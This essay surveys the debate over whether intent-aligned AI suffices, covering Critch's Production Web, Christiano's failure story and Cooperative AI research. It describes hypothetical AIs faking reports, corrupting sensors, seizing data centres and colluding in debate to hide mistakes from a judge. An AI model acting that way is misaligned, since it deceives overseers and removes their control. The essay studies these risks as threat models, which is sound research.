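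### Kosoy's three outcomes

Kosoy recast the dispute as a question about which of three things progresses fastest: AI capability, the alignment of one system with one user, or the alignment of all AI systems together with society. If capability runs ahead of alignment with users, powerful AI serves nobody and the future contains almost nothing that people value. If alignment with users keeps up but alignment with society doesn't, a small minority with loyal AI gains absolute power and abuses it, perhaps after wars between factions. If both keep up, everyone benefits. She thought the second outcome was arguably better than the first, though not in every imaginable case. The second outcome is also a counterexample to the strong form of the sufficiency claim, since every powerful AI in it faithfully serves its principal.

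She thought much depended on how expensive powerful AI will be. If building it takes an enormous investment, one project may end up with all the power, and its AI would have to be democratic by design or have very secure controls on who can use it. If it is cheap, ordinary people's systems could together match those of companies and governments. People would then need AI that is good at coordinating, but not AI that serves many users at once. Between these extremes, she expected the free market to favour those who already have capital until everyone else became irrelevant. She thought only regulation that spread access to AI could prevent this, and she compared such regulation to the state's monopoly on violence.

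The sufficiency claim looks most plausible where AI is cheap, because a fair bargain is easier to reach when most people have a loyal system to bargain for them. But Herd's worry about the spread of powerful AI is also greatest there, because many people could then use it to cause a catastrophe.

Kosoy was less convinced than Critch that alignment with society should be the main focus, and wanted more detailed arguments. Christiano doubted that the unequal future she described was what worried Critch, who seemed to him more concerned with failures in which no one gets what they want. Critch responded to Kosoy with a March 2021 post that tells stories of that kind of failure. He said the stories illustrated the processes behind most of the probability he gave to human extinction from advanced AI.

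## The dispute over the Production Web story

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch published on 31 March 2021, tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause. Most of the argument that followed was about one of these stories, the Production Web. Critch thought it showed what can go wrong even when companies have made their AI systems do roughly what they want, while Christiano and Kosoy thought it showed what happens when companies have failed to do so.

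### How the story goes

Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which study a company's cash flows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

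Highly automated companies also negotiate faster, and they start to trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities link up with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given raw materials, a site and electricity. Together these firms need nothing from companies outside the group, which Critch calls a production web. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of the firms have retired all their workers on generous terms.

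People get many cheap goods but can no longer check on the firms. The firms find ordinary banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leave regulators no useful paper trail. Lawyers struggle to build a case under antitrust rules based on consumer welfare, because consumers are plainly better off. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended to stop and people are too dependent on them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines can do without, gradually run out.

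In the comments, Critch explained how the boards lose control. At first each automated chief executive meets its board regularly so the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less closely, and they answer, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to arrange a deal. If Alder and Birch each had an automated chief executive, skipping the meetings would be like skipping the safety tests, because each company would gain speed by doing it whatever the other did.

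### What a robust agent-agnostic process explains

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is one that tends to reach the same result whichever particular agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It doesn't much matter who walks in front and chooses the route, so the process is agent-agnostic. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to stay away. Critch suspected that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company may likewise be harder and less effective than changing the structure they all work in.

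To show this, he retold the Production Web story with the roles changed, and every version ends in extinction. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate instead of losing the firms' business, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. In the fastest version, automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency are covering the Earth with factories by the second year.

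The concept is meant to explain this common ending, which competitive pressure produces even when the events leading up to it differ. Any firm or country that is slow to automate loses business until it automates or becomes irrelevant. An observer can therefore predict that people will lose control of production without predicting which jobs will disappear first. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who had helped Critch with the concept, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that roles, such as producer and consumer, and the structure of the market explain the result better than the choices of particular firms do.

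Critch thought some such processes were good, and he endorsed a proposal for competition among private suppliers of regulation as an example. He also thought a disaster could be explained both by competition and by what each agent did. If competition is the cause, one remedy is to reduce the pressure to produce and find more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other. If the agents' behavior is the cause, one remedy is to give every agent a strong preference against human extinction. He called both remedies valuable and "arguably necessary".

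A later reviewer pointed out that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, whereas big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. More work on the story might answer this objection. The concept also has a more basic limit. It explains why replacing one participant wouldn't change the result, but not why replacing all of them wouldn't. For example, a group on its way to a restaurant won't get there if everyone in it would rather go home. The sufficiency claim is about a world in which every powerful AI system is loyal, so the story counts against it only if the systems in the story are loyal too.

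### Whether the AIs in the story are aligned

Kosoy wrote that the management assistants were not aligned with the goals of their own users, and that the story therefore gave no reason to think the world needed a new kind of technical alignment research. Critch replied that he wasn't asking for a new kind, only for more work in existing fields such as multi-agent learning and fairness. He also asked whether she was inferring misalignment from the bad ending or from a particular decision by one of the systems.

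His question matters because counting every catastrophe as proof of misalignment makes the sufficiency claim true by definition, and the claim then no longer helps settle whether loyal systems can help rivals agree. Christiano avoided this by trying to find the point at which a loyal company would have acted differently, and he disliked definitions on which "alignment" means producing good outcomes.

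He accepted most of the early story. A company loyal to its shareholders would also automate, join the network of trades and produce about as efficiently as possible. It would differ in what it did with the proceeds, which it would hand over to the shareholders or use as they wished. Christiano therefore wanted to know why any of these companies would aim at something like maximum production, and how the aim of benefiting shareholders could disappear if all the machines had it. When oxygen ran short, he would expect loyal machines to work as hard at securing it as they did at securing electricity. (Critch's answer that companies with other aims would outgrow the loyal ones led to the dispute about saving rates.)

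Critch answered that the machines were less aligned by the time the oxygen ran short. The companies had reached agreements on simple aims, such as raising production, but not on complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. Each board had approved the loss of alignment in its own company while wishing the other boards would stop doing the same.

Christiano considered this a paradigm example of misalignment, since the system keeps its board "locally happy" while drifting further and further from what the board really wants. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and will give them back only if you check on him every day. He thought alignment research was trying to prevent such cases.

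The order to stop the meetings could affect an automated chief executive in two ways. It could leave a loyal system less well informed. If the directors changed their minds about closing a factory, for example, the system would close it anyway because nobody had told it. By Christiano's 2018 definition that system is still aligned, like the assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. Or the order could expose a system that had served the board only while the board was watching. Cancelling meetings can't make a loyal system disloyal, and a loyal system would know without a meeting that its directors want to stay alive. The end of the story requires the second kind of system, so Christiano and Kosoy have the stronger argument on this point.

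Critch's position is stronger in the middle of the story. Suppose Alder can buy either an AI chief executive that cares about what the directors want or a faster one that only pursues sales targets. If Birch has bought the faster one, Alder's directors may buy it too, even though they know it doesn't care what they want. Christiano agreed that the people in the story face a trade-off between alignment and other goals, but argued that progress on alignment improves that trade-off. On this reading, the Production Web gives a reason to doubt that every powerful AI system would stay loyal once companies were competing, even if engineers knew how to build loyal ones, but it doesn't refute the claim that intent alignment suffices.

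Critch quotes a case from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, in which a businessman called Bob knowingly accepts an arrangement that gives him a thriving business and gives his AI the distant future, which he never cared about. The AI isn't aligned, because it has its own values, but it could get its way only because Bob was content to let others bear the consequences. A perfectly loyal AI would also have acted on Bob's indifference.

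### Whether companies would solve the problem unaided

Christiano also thought the story clashed with Critch's view that ordinary commercial incentives would take care of single/single alignment. In the story, trillion-dollar companies try to make their systems do what they want and fail so badly that their shareholders end up with nothing. If that can happen, he argued, alignment needs more people working on it.

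Critch replied that companies would release their systems once they were reliable enough to give each owner a competitive advantage, which is a lower standard than being reliable enough for a world economy in which humans survive. This makes the story consistent but weakens his claim that industry will solve alignment. An AI chief executive that will one day stop paying its shareholders is unreliable even by their standards, and they keep it only because the fault shows up late. Critch wasn't asking Christiano to change fields, but he thought the next researcher to arrive would do more good by working on how AI-assisted companies and countries can bargain. He would reconsider if the big technology companies stopped trying to make their systems obey.

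Christiano also noticed that Critch's argument seemed to apply to people as well as machines, since people who produce and save more gain influence too. Critch agreed, and thought humanity was already on a slippery slope, because many workers feel that employers use them in ways unrelated to anything they value. Christiano saw this as evidence that the economy serves owners and skilled workers better than others, which is a different complaint from companies failing their own shareholders. Another commenter doubted that companies serve even their shareholders properly today, because companies try to raise the share price, which may not benefit shareholders who, for example, live downstream from the company's chemical plant.

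### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought that he and Christiano were partly talking past each other, because Christiano seemed to use "aligned" as a yes-or-no property, whereas Critch meant a quantity that a system can have more or less of. He considered the yes-or-no usage unsafe because it treats numbers very close to 1 as if they were exactly 1. Multiplying 1 by itself any number of times gives 1, but 0.9999^(10^6) is about 4 × 10^−44, which is effectively zero.

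The example can be read as the chance that a million decisions, each 99.99 per cent likely to be harmless, all turn out well, much as in Critch's earlier calculation about a million uses of an AI system. This assumes that the decisions succeed or fail independently. If they all came from a single design with a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a fatal flaw, the chance that nothing went wrong would still be 99.99 per cent. With a hundred independent designs, each making ten thousand decisions, it would be about 99 per cent. Companies tend to run many copies of a few models, so their mistakes are probably far from independent. That improves the odds of having no failures at all, but means that a failure may hit everyone at once. The example also doesn't distinguish between small mistakes and large ones. A million such decisions would produce about a hundred harmful ones on average, which would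 not be a catastrophe if they were all just bad purchases.

The example fits the Production Web better if it describes gradual erosion. Suppose that each time a board loosens its control, the system keeps 99.99 per cent of whatever alignment it had left. This version involves no chance, but it assumes that every change pushes the system in the same direction and that nobody ever corrects it. If the board closed just 1 per cent of the gap between the system and perfect alignment after each change, alignment would settle at about 99 per cent, however many changes followed. The boards in the story could make such corrections at their regular meetings, but they give those meetings up.

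Critch also raised the possibility that any system aligned well enough will correct itself towards perfect alignment, as a ball anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. "Aligned" could then simply mean "inside the bowl". He doubted that the bowl was wide, or that anyone could say where its edge was without knowing what other parties would demand in a bargain.

Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and thought it too messy to capture in a single number. This didn't change his verdict on the Production Web, because he thought its companies weren't even approximately aligned with their shareholders.

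Another commenter suggested that Christiano and Critch might really be disagreeing about how much effort the meetings take. If a few people can correct a system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, as Critch believed. If correcting it takes a large share of the effort that went into training it, it was badly misaligned. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected checks to become much harder as AI grew more capable, and that Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but still be too slow for a company under competitive pressure. Neither confirmed this, but it would explain why they recommended different work. Better technical methods can make a difficult check easier. If the check is already easy and companies skip it only to keep pace with rivals, an agreement among them to keep checking would help more.

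### Christiano's version of the disaster

A week after Critch's post, on 7 April 2021, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He had written it some months earlier and noted its similarity to Critch's. In Christiano's story, AI systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons, and their work soon becomes too complicated for people to follow, so people judge it by results. At first the results are sometimes fake. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist. In a war game, defensive drones let the enemy take a city after faking messages from the city that all is well.

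People correct these faults by penalising the systems for any deception discovered later, and by adding more cameras, more auditors and auditors to check the auditors. The corrections work for years, and people are healthier and better off than ever. But machines now build and maintain the sensors. Eventually the machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres, replace the records with ones that always show good results, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

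"Outer" in the title refers to a fault in the goal that training gives a system, as opposed to a system picking up some other goal by accident. Each machine in the story looks for plans whose results people will judge to be good in hindsight, which is not the same as wanting the results to be good. Critch asked whether the misalignment was in the individual machines or in the system as a whole, and Christiano answered that every machine was misaligned. A loyal watchdog would have explained how the sensors might fail and advised people on how to prevent it, but the watchdogs in the story frighten or reassure people depending on what those people have asked for. Christiano said explicitly that the story was not about helpful, well-intentioned machines whose interactions led to a bad outcome.

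Rivalry between countries still matters in this version. People could shut the machines down for quite a long time, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and the AI systems can show its leaders convincing forecasts of what will happen if China doesn't stop too. Christiano accepted that people could have avoided the disaster in many ways, including by foreseeing it and making deals. He presented the story as a case where alignment is harder, and society handles AI more competently, than he expected. The story also gives reason to doubt that institutions could keep slightly misaligned systems in check forever by watching them closely, since the people in it do this until the watching itself depends on machines.

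Shah compared the two stories in his newsletter. He found both plausible and very similar, although Critch presented his as a failure of coordination and Christiano presented his as a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought, and Critch agreed, that both failures contribute a great deal, and that neither story would be very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe.

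If a disaster requires both serious misalignment and a failure by rivals to coordinate, its probability is the chance of misalignment multiplied by the chance that coordination then fails. If those chances are 40 and 50 per cent, for example, the risk is 20 per cent, and halving either one reduces it to 10 per cent. Shah's verdict therefore doesn't settle which problem researchers should work on, since that depends on which chance is easier to reduce. He guessed that intent alignment was the better choice for technical research, but he thought a person's interest in the subject mattered more, and Critch emphatically agreed with that point.

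The verdict supports a limited version of the sufficiency claim, in which solving intent alignment would prevent these two disasters. Christiano said it would prevent the Production Web, but added that AI progress creates or worsens many other existential risks. Shulman also thought the Production Web would be very hard to bring about if governments and companies had loyal advisers. The claim is harder to make about the Flash War, because the machines there may be doing what their governments told them to do.

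By the end of the exchange, Christiano and Critch agreed on much. Christiano "definitely" accepted that an aligned system "isn't automatically successful at bargaining". He also thought that AI might make cooperation easier or harder, and that working to make it easier could be worthwhile. Critch accepted that, for any given release date, better alignment is good and complements better cooperation. He also admitted that he should have written "bargaining failure" in more places in the story, as he had thought this reading was obvious. They still disagreed about remedies. Christiano thought that reasonably aligned AI systems would have much the same trouble coordinating as people do, so improving existing institutions was generally more useful than studying cooperation among machines. Critch thought technical research could improve human institutions too, and gave the example of blockchain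 contracts that execute automatically.

### Industries that no longer need people

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, retells the Production Web story with some changes and lists it under harms for which no single group is mainly responsible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had earlier modeled humanity's relations with all its machines as those between one human and one machine. In *TASRA*, he and Critch write that this view "is not enough".

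In the new version, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. This partly answers Christiano's question about where the companies' strange goals come from. It also makes it easier to call the companies misaligned, since a program that copies what executives do isn't necessarily trying to do what the owners want.

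Critch and Russell break the story into four steps. First, AI spreads while it is useful to its users. Second, competition pushes institutions to hand over control to AI, to speed up their own work and to deal more quickly with other automated companies. Third, people can't agree on when to slow down or by how much. Fourth, the companies become able to supply each other with everything they need, so neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect human well-being. On this analysis, the outcome depends on whether the industry as a whole still needs people as workers or customers, rather than on how faithful each system is to its board.

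They offer several comparisons. Colonies that once depended on a home country became strong enough to revolt. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else, so they end up guarding the tree. People built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulators. The oil comparison supports Critch's general point better than his own story does. Oil companies have harmed other people while making a great deal of money for their shareholders, so an industry can do damage while still serving its owners. Unlike a self-contained production web, though, oil companies still need living customers.

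In October 2024, Critch returned to the subject of industries that stop needing humans in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a post about why he works on AI for healthcare. Healthcare is a good place to resist the trend because hospitals need patients, whereas an automated mine or steelworks can supply other machines indefinitely. The more of the economy that exists to look after people, the harder it is for companies to trade only with each other. But hospitals treat patients because somebody pays for the treatment. If machines did all the work, the money would have to come from people who owned the machines, or from governments able to tax them.

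## The Cooperative AI reply: cooperation as a separate skill

Christiano granted in 2021 that an aligned system might still bargain badly. Other researchers were already studying this problem by then. They argue that cooperating with rivals takes abilities that loyalty to one principal doesn't provide, and that AI developers should study those abilities and build them deliberately.

### Where alignment ends and cooperation begins

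Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) gave the field its name in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Allan Dafoe worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and most of his co-authors worked at the AI company DeepMind. They describe alignment as a "vertical" coordination problem, in which one human principal has priority over one machine. Cooperative AI deals with "horizontal" problems among several principals, all of whose preferences count. If alignment succeeds, the human and the machine want the same thing, which is the easiest case of cooperation. Giving Alder and Birch a loyal adviser each solves the vertical problem for both of them, but the horizontal problem between them remains.

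Cooperative AI takes what each party wants as given and looks for ways to make all of them better off. Dafoe and his co-authors treat it as a complement to alignment, and they want cooperation to join safety, fairness and interpretability among the recognised aims of AI research. They don't attribute to anyone the view that alignment is enough. Dafoe and five colleagues made the case to a wider scientific audience in a 2021 *Nature* comment, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". The 2020 paper also led to a $15 million foundation for such work, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, an online summary from Dafoe's centre, GovAI.

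Eleven months before that paper, Clifton (2020) set out a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. He was concerned with wars, extortion, arms races and other interactions that destroy value between owners of AI that changes the world at least as much as farming or industry did. He quotes Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment and treats misalignment as one of several factors that will shape those interactions. One of his open questions is whether aligned systems could cooperate with misaligned ones.

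Clifton doesn't name an opponent either, but two of his remarks apply to loyal systems. He notes that cooperation can fail among people who use powerful but narrow AI tools, even though those tools have no goals of their own. He also suspects that failures between agents that represent human values may be especially harmful when one side makes threats, because an extortionist can threaten the lives of the people an agent serves, but can threaten a paperclip-making AI only with the loss of paperclips.

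The bluntest statement is in a later agenda, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientists Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023). They write that aligning individual agents "is not sufficient" for the whole system of agents to be well aligned. They use a worked example to answer an unnamed opponent who "might argue" that careful alignment would ideally prevent strategic problems between AI systems from arising at all.

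### Two agents that are almost perfectly aligned

In the example, two AI agents each supply half of a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its half. The service's quality is that of its worse half, and this is all humanity cares about. Each agent's score is the service's quality plus a bonus of 4 points if its own half is the worse one, 2 points if the halves are equal, and nothing otherwise.

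If both agents choose 7, each scores 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 scores 6 + 4 = 10 and leaves its partner with 6. The partner then does better by dropping to 5, which earns it 9, and the undercutting continues until both choose 0. Each then scores 2, and an agent that raised its quality alone would score 0. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives the worst service the two could provide. The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the game in 1994 as the Traveler's Dilemma.

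Conitzer and Oesterheld add that more quality levels can bring the agents arbitrarily close to perfect alignment. On a scale up to 7,000, the extra 4 points would be less than 0.1 per cent of the best result, and quality would still fall to 0. In their second reading, each agent is perfectly aligned with a different part of humanity, and the two parts want slightly different things. This reading fits the sufficiency claim because both agents are then entirely loyal.

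The example shows that loyalty isn't enough when agents can't talk, inspect each other or sign anything. But the sufficiency claim assumes that AI systems will do all three. Two agents able to sign a contract to supply quality 7 would sign it, because each would rather score 9 than 2. So the argument depends on whether loyal systems would be able to make and keep such a contract.

### What a loyal adviser could lack

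Dafoe and colleagues divide the requirements of cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate each with a small game, and each game shows how a perfectly loyal adviser could fail its principal.

**Understanding** means predicting what others will do and why. Dafoe's team imagine two researchers choosing what to work on. One is happy with either topic as long as they work together, and the other will choose topic C whatever happens. Both do best if they meet at C, but the flexible researcher may not know this and may choose the other topic. With the scores in the example, the flexible researcher should choose C if the chance of meeting a colleague there is above about 52 per cent. If Alder and Birch faced the same kind of choice between two safety-testing standards, an adviser that misread Birch and put the chance of meeting at Birch's standard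 at 40 per cent would steer Alder to the wrong one, even if the adviser were loyal to Alder.

**Communication** matters when understanding alone isn't enough to settle what will happen. In the version of the race where each racing company adds an 8 per cent risk of disaster, Alder should pause if it trusts Birch to pause, and race if it doesn't. Birch is in the same position. A sincere message from Alder would be enough if Birch's adviser receives it in time, interprets it correctly and believes it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and the United States and the Soviet Union afterwards set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow.

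Loyalty can get in the way of cooperation. Clifton draws on the political scientist James Fearon's theory that rational rivals may fight because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to misstate it. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 10 points to each, the stronger would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 3 points by fighting. War is then worth an average of 3 points to the stronger country and 1 to the weaker. If both trusted a simulator to fight the war for them and accepted its result, the stronger would still get the territory 60 per cent of the time, but neither would suffer the losses from fighting, so the values would rise to 6 and 4. But the countries would first have to agree on the 60 per cent, and an adviser loyal to the weaker country may have good reason to argue for 50. Clifton sees a danger of endless regress,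 in which the parties have to bargain over the facts before they can bargain over the territory.

The original race calls for **commitment**. Both companies know all the scores and can talk as long as they like, and both still race. Conitzer and Oesterheld happen to use the same scores for their prisoner's dilemma. One company could escape the race by binding itself to pause if and only if the other pauses. Birch would then score 3 points for pausing and 1 for racing. Without some such device, a loyal adviser still has to recommend racing.

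Conditional promises like these are hard for one party to construct alone, because they bind it to a complicated pattern of behaviour. Dafoe's team give a political example. A number of American states have each passed a law awarding their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, but the laws take effect only once enough states have joined, so no state gives anything up before then. The same structure would suit a race with many companies, where no single rival's promise is worth much.

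**Institutions** are the rules, customs and organisations within which the parties deal with one another. When rival navigation apps send every driver down the same side street, making any one app more skilful doesn't prevent the jam. A toll could, or a shared routing service that drivers had good reason to join. Dafoe's team cite Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions, which changes the game itself, is the harder and more important part of cooperation. This part also fits the idea of a skill least well, because an institution doesn't belong to any one adviser, and a loyal AI can help design a toll but can't impose it.

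Repetition is the simplest such change. Suppose Alder and Birch face the same race repeatedly, and each pauses until the other races, then races in every later round. The first company to race gets 4 points in that round and 1 point in each later round, instead of 3 points in every round. With these scores, pausing gives a higher expected score if the chance of another round is always more than one in three.

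Conitzer and Oesterheld think this is too brittle to rely on. Some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once. Conitzer and Catherine Moon had also studied repeated games on a social network, where news of a betrayal spreads from one player to the next. As they gradually changed the conditions, the largest group able to sustain cooperation suddenly dropped from everybody to nobody.

### Whether capable systems will learn this anyway

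The obvious objection is that understanding rivals, being believed and making binding promises are useful for almost any goal, so a system that becomes good at everything else should become good at these too. Companies will also pay for these skills because they want advisers that negotiate good deals. On this view, cooperation is one more capability that the AI industry will develop without encouragement. Kosoy and Shulman strengthen the objection by suggesting that aligned systems could design any missing methods themselves.

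Experiments with learning algorithms give some reason for doubt. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard algorithms playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas settle on mutual defection, even though cooperative equilibria exist. The same thing happens when the players can read each other's code. These learners were loyal in the narrow sense that each pursued only its own score, so disloyalty can't explain the result. Researchers have since developed algorithms that take account of how the opponent is learning, to try to reach better equilibria.

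Both sides can use this evidence. It supports the view that cooperation doesn't arise automatically, since somebody had to design for it. But the standard learners are simple programs that adjust their behaviour by trial and error and have no model of the dilemma, which makes them very different from a language model that can explain the prisoner's dilemma to its user. A test of the sufficiency claim would give language models separate principals, let them negotiate and sign enforceable deals, and check whether stronger models reached better deals than weaker ones while staying faithful to the people they represented.

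Dafoe and colleagues also cite research arguing that firms which let algorithms set their prices may end up colluding, even if the algorithms never exchange a message. Whether learning machines cooperate by default therefore seems to depend on the details of the situation, and they may cooperate where people don't want them to.

More intelligence can even make cooperation harder. Suppose Alder and Birch know that they will face the race exactly ten times. Both will race in the tenth round, since there are no later rounds to consider. Both can foresee this, so neither has later cooperation to lose by racing in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who can't follow the reasoning that far, or don't expect their rival to, may cooperate for most of the game. Dafoe's team also point to experiments in which people gave more to a common fund when they had to decide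 quickly, though attempts to replicate this have had mixed results. The ten-round argument is more secure, but a clever adviser would know it too and look for a contract before the first round, so greater intelligence hurts mainly where contracts aren't available.

Clifton gives a different reason why skill at bargaining might not arrive by default. As long as people stay in charge, an AI system bargains the way its overseers want, and he doesn't expect overseers to bargain rationally. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. People typically refuse very unequal offers. If Birch offered a treaty worth 4.5 points to itself and 1.2 to Alder, Alder's managers might reject it out of indignation and go back to a race worth 1. A loyal adviser would point out the loss and then do as they said.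 This weakness is a consequence of loyalty, so greater ability in the machine wouldn't remove it. (The managers may simply care about not being exploited, in which case the refusal serves them well and the collective outcome is still a race.)

Even two excellent bargainers can fail to agree if they have different ideas of a fair deal. Clifton lists several standard rules for choosing among possible agreements. One maximizes the total gain, the Nash rule maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, and an egalitarian rule maximizes the smaller gain. The table applies these three rules to three imaginary treaties between Alder and Birch, measuring each company's gain against what it would get from racing.

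| Treaty | Alder's gain | Birch's gain | Total | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder leads, Birch gets a fee | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Alder leads, Birch gets a share | 5 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| Joint project | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The largest-total rule selects the fee, the Nash rule selects the share, and the egalitarian rule selects the joint project. Both companies would do better under any of these treaties than by racing. But if Alder's adviser is firmly committed to the first rule and Birch's to the third, the companies race. Clifton discusses having each side commit to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a particular fair split, and he warns that this fails when the two sides calculate the split differently. A commitment to a procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, would be more robust. But the advisers would have to agree on the procedure before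 either had committed to a rule, and each could prefer a different procedure.

This is why the Cooperative AI researchers care about timing. Dafoe's team argue that cooperation depends on shared vocabularies, precedents and protocols, so a society that deploys many AI systems before working these out may get locked into bad ones, as a country gets locked into driving on one side of the road. Clifton similarly argues that whether rivals can inspect an AI system may depend on engineering decisions its developers made years earlier. Dafoe's team may be right about protocols, but later systems could replace a bad protocol more easily than drivers can change sides, since software is easier to update than people's habits. The argument about inspection is stronger, because a developer can't easily make an opaque system transparent once a crisis has begun.

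Clifton later conceded part of the objection. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out several conditions that must hold for such work to be useful.

### Cooperation that only machines could manage

Some properties of AI could make cooperation easier than it is for people. Different principals may well use copies of the same system. If Alder's and Birch's advisers are nearly identical, each might reason that the other will probably make the same recommendation it does. If the chance of a match is *s*, pausing scores 3*s* on average, since a company that pauses scores 3 if the other also pauses and 0 if the other races. Racing scores *s* + 4(1 − *s*) on average, so pausing is better once *s* is above two-thirds.

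Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because choosing to pause is good evidence that the other adviser will pause. It is unsound under causal decision theory, because one adviser's choice doesn't cause the other's, and racing is better whatever the other does. The dispute has had little practical importance because most people never meet an exact copy of themselves, but software is routinely copied. Some common learning methods behave as causal decision theory recommends, and others as evidential decision theory does. A company that trains an adviser may therefore be deciding, without knowing it, whether the adviser will cooperate with its twin.

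AI systems could also read each other's code, as in the program equilibrium described earlier. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is of limited use, because two companies are unlikely to run the same code. Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant program. It cooperates with a probability of 1 per cent, and otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and makes the same choice the other program made. When two such programs meet, each simulation contains another simulation, but every level has a 1 per cent chance of ending the chain. The chain therefore ends after about a hundred levels on average, and the choice to cooperate passes back up through the simulations.

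In the race, a company that ran this program against an identical one would score 3. A rival that always raced would find it pausing only 1 per cent of the time and would average 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03, so it would do better to adopt the program too. Verification is still the weak point, as it was for systems that modify themselves. Clifton describes two robots that show each other their code and then each press a button, with no guarantee that either presses the button its code chose.

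### Skill that works against outsiders

Dafoe and colleagues devote a section to the harm their research could do. Better cooperation benefits those who take part but may harm everyone else. Anonymous currencies and reputation systems help criminals cooperate, and bidders who collude at an auction cheat the seller. Many of the same skills also serve coercion. An adviser that understands what Birch fears can write a treaty that reassures Birch or a threat that exploits the fear, and a reliable way of making promises can also be used to make threats. Clifton, who shares this worry, points out that the law will enforce a contract but won't usually help someone make a threat credible by arranging to go to jail if he fails to carry it out. A general commitment technology might work for both.

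Conitzer and Oesterheld also raise a problem for AI safety, since some safety methods rely on AI systems competing. In a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Systems that were good at cooperating might agree not to expose them. If both were truly loyal to the judge, they would have no reason to make such an agreement, so the danger is greatest when cooperative skill is combined with imperfect alignment.

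If every AI system is loyal, collusion would look like the price-fixing deal Alder and Birch could make at their customers' expense. People could also be shut out without anyone planning it. Dafoe's team expect machines to develop ways of communicating with each other that are fast and hard for people to interpret. An agreement that two advisers negotiated in such a language might be excellent, but Alder's managers would have to sign it on trust, and a regulator would have no record of the negotiation it could read.

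In reply, Dafoe and his co-authors hypothesise that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to leave people better off overall. They give three reasons. Cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. Larger cooperative groups also seem to have done better through history than small predatory ones, from single cells to organisms and from tribes to states.

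The argument about cancelling out depends on the gains reaching everyone at about the same time. If a few companies get skilled negotiators years before their customers do, the customers lose in the meantime. The historical argument has a similar gap, because the tribes that states absorbed were often not better off. Dafoe's team leave open when the harms outweigh the benefits, but they suggest favouring skills that help cooperation more than coercion. A legal contract, for example, takes effect only when all the parties consent, whereas one party can make a threat alone.

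Clifton takes up Tobias Baumann's proposal to make threats less harmful by giving an AI a "surrogate goal". Suppose an extortionist threatens something that Alder's managers care about. If Alder gives in, it loses 5 points and the extortionist gains 5. If Alder refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, Alder loses 10 and the extortionist loses 2. Alder's AI then adopts an additional goal that the managers don't care about, such as preserving a worthless painting, and reacts to threats against the painting exactly as it would to the original threat. If the extortionist would lose only 1.9 points by carrying out the threat against the painting, a rational extortionist threatens the painting instead. When a negotiation fails, the extortionist burns the painting and Alder loses nothing it values.

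Alder still loses 5 points whenever its AI gives in, so the method only removes the worst outcome. The extortionist also has to believe that the AI really cares about the painting. The scheme fits awkwardly with intent alignment, because the AI has to act on a goal its principal doesn't share. A principal who understood the scheme could approve of it, but an AI that adopted such a goal without asking would be hard to tell apart from a disloyal one.

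### Dangers that no single agent carries

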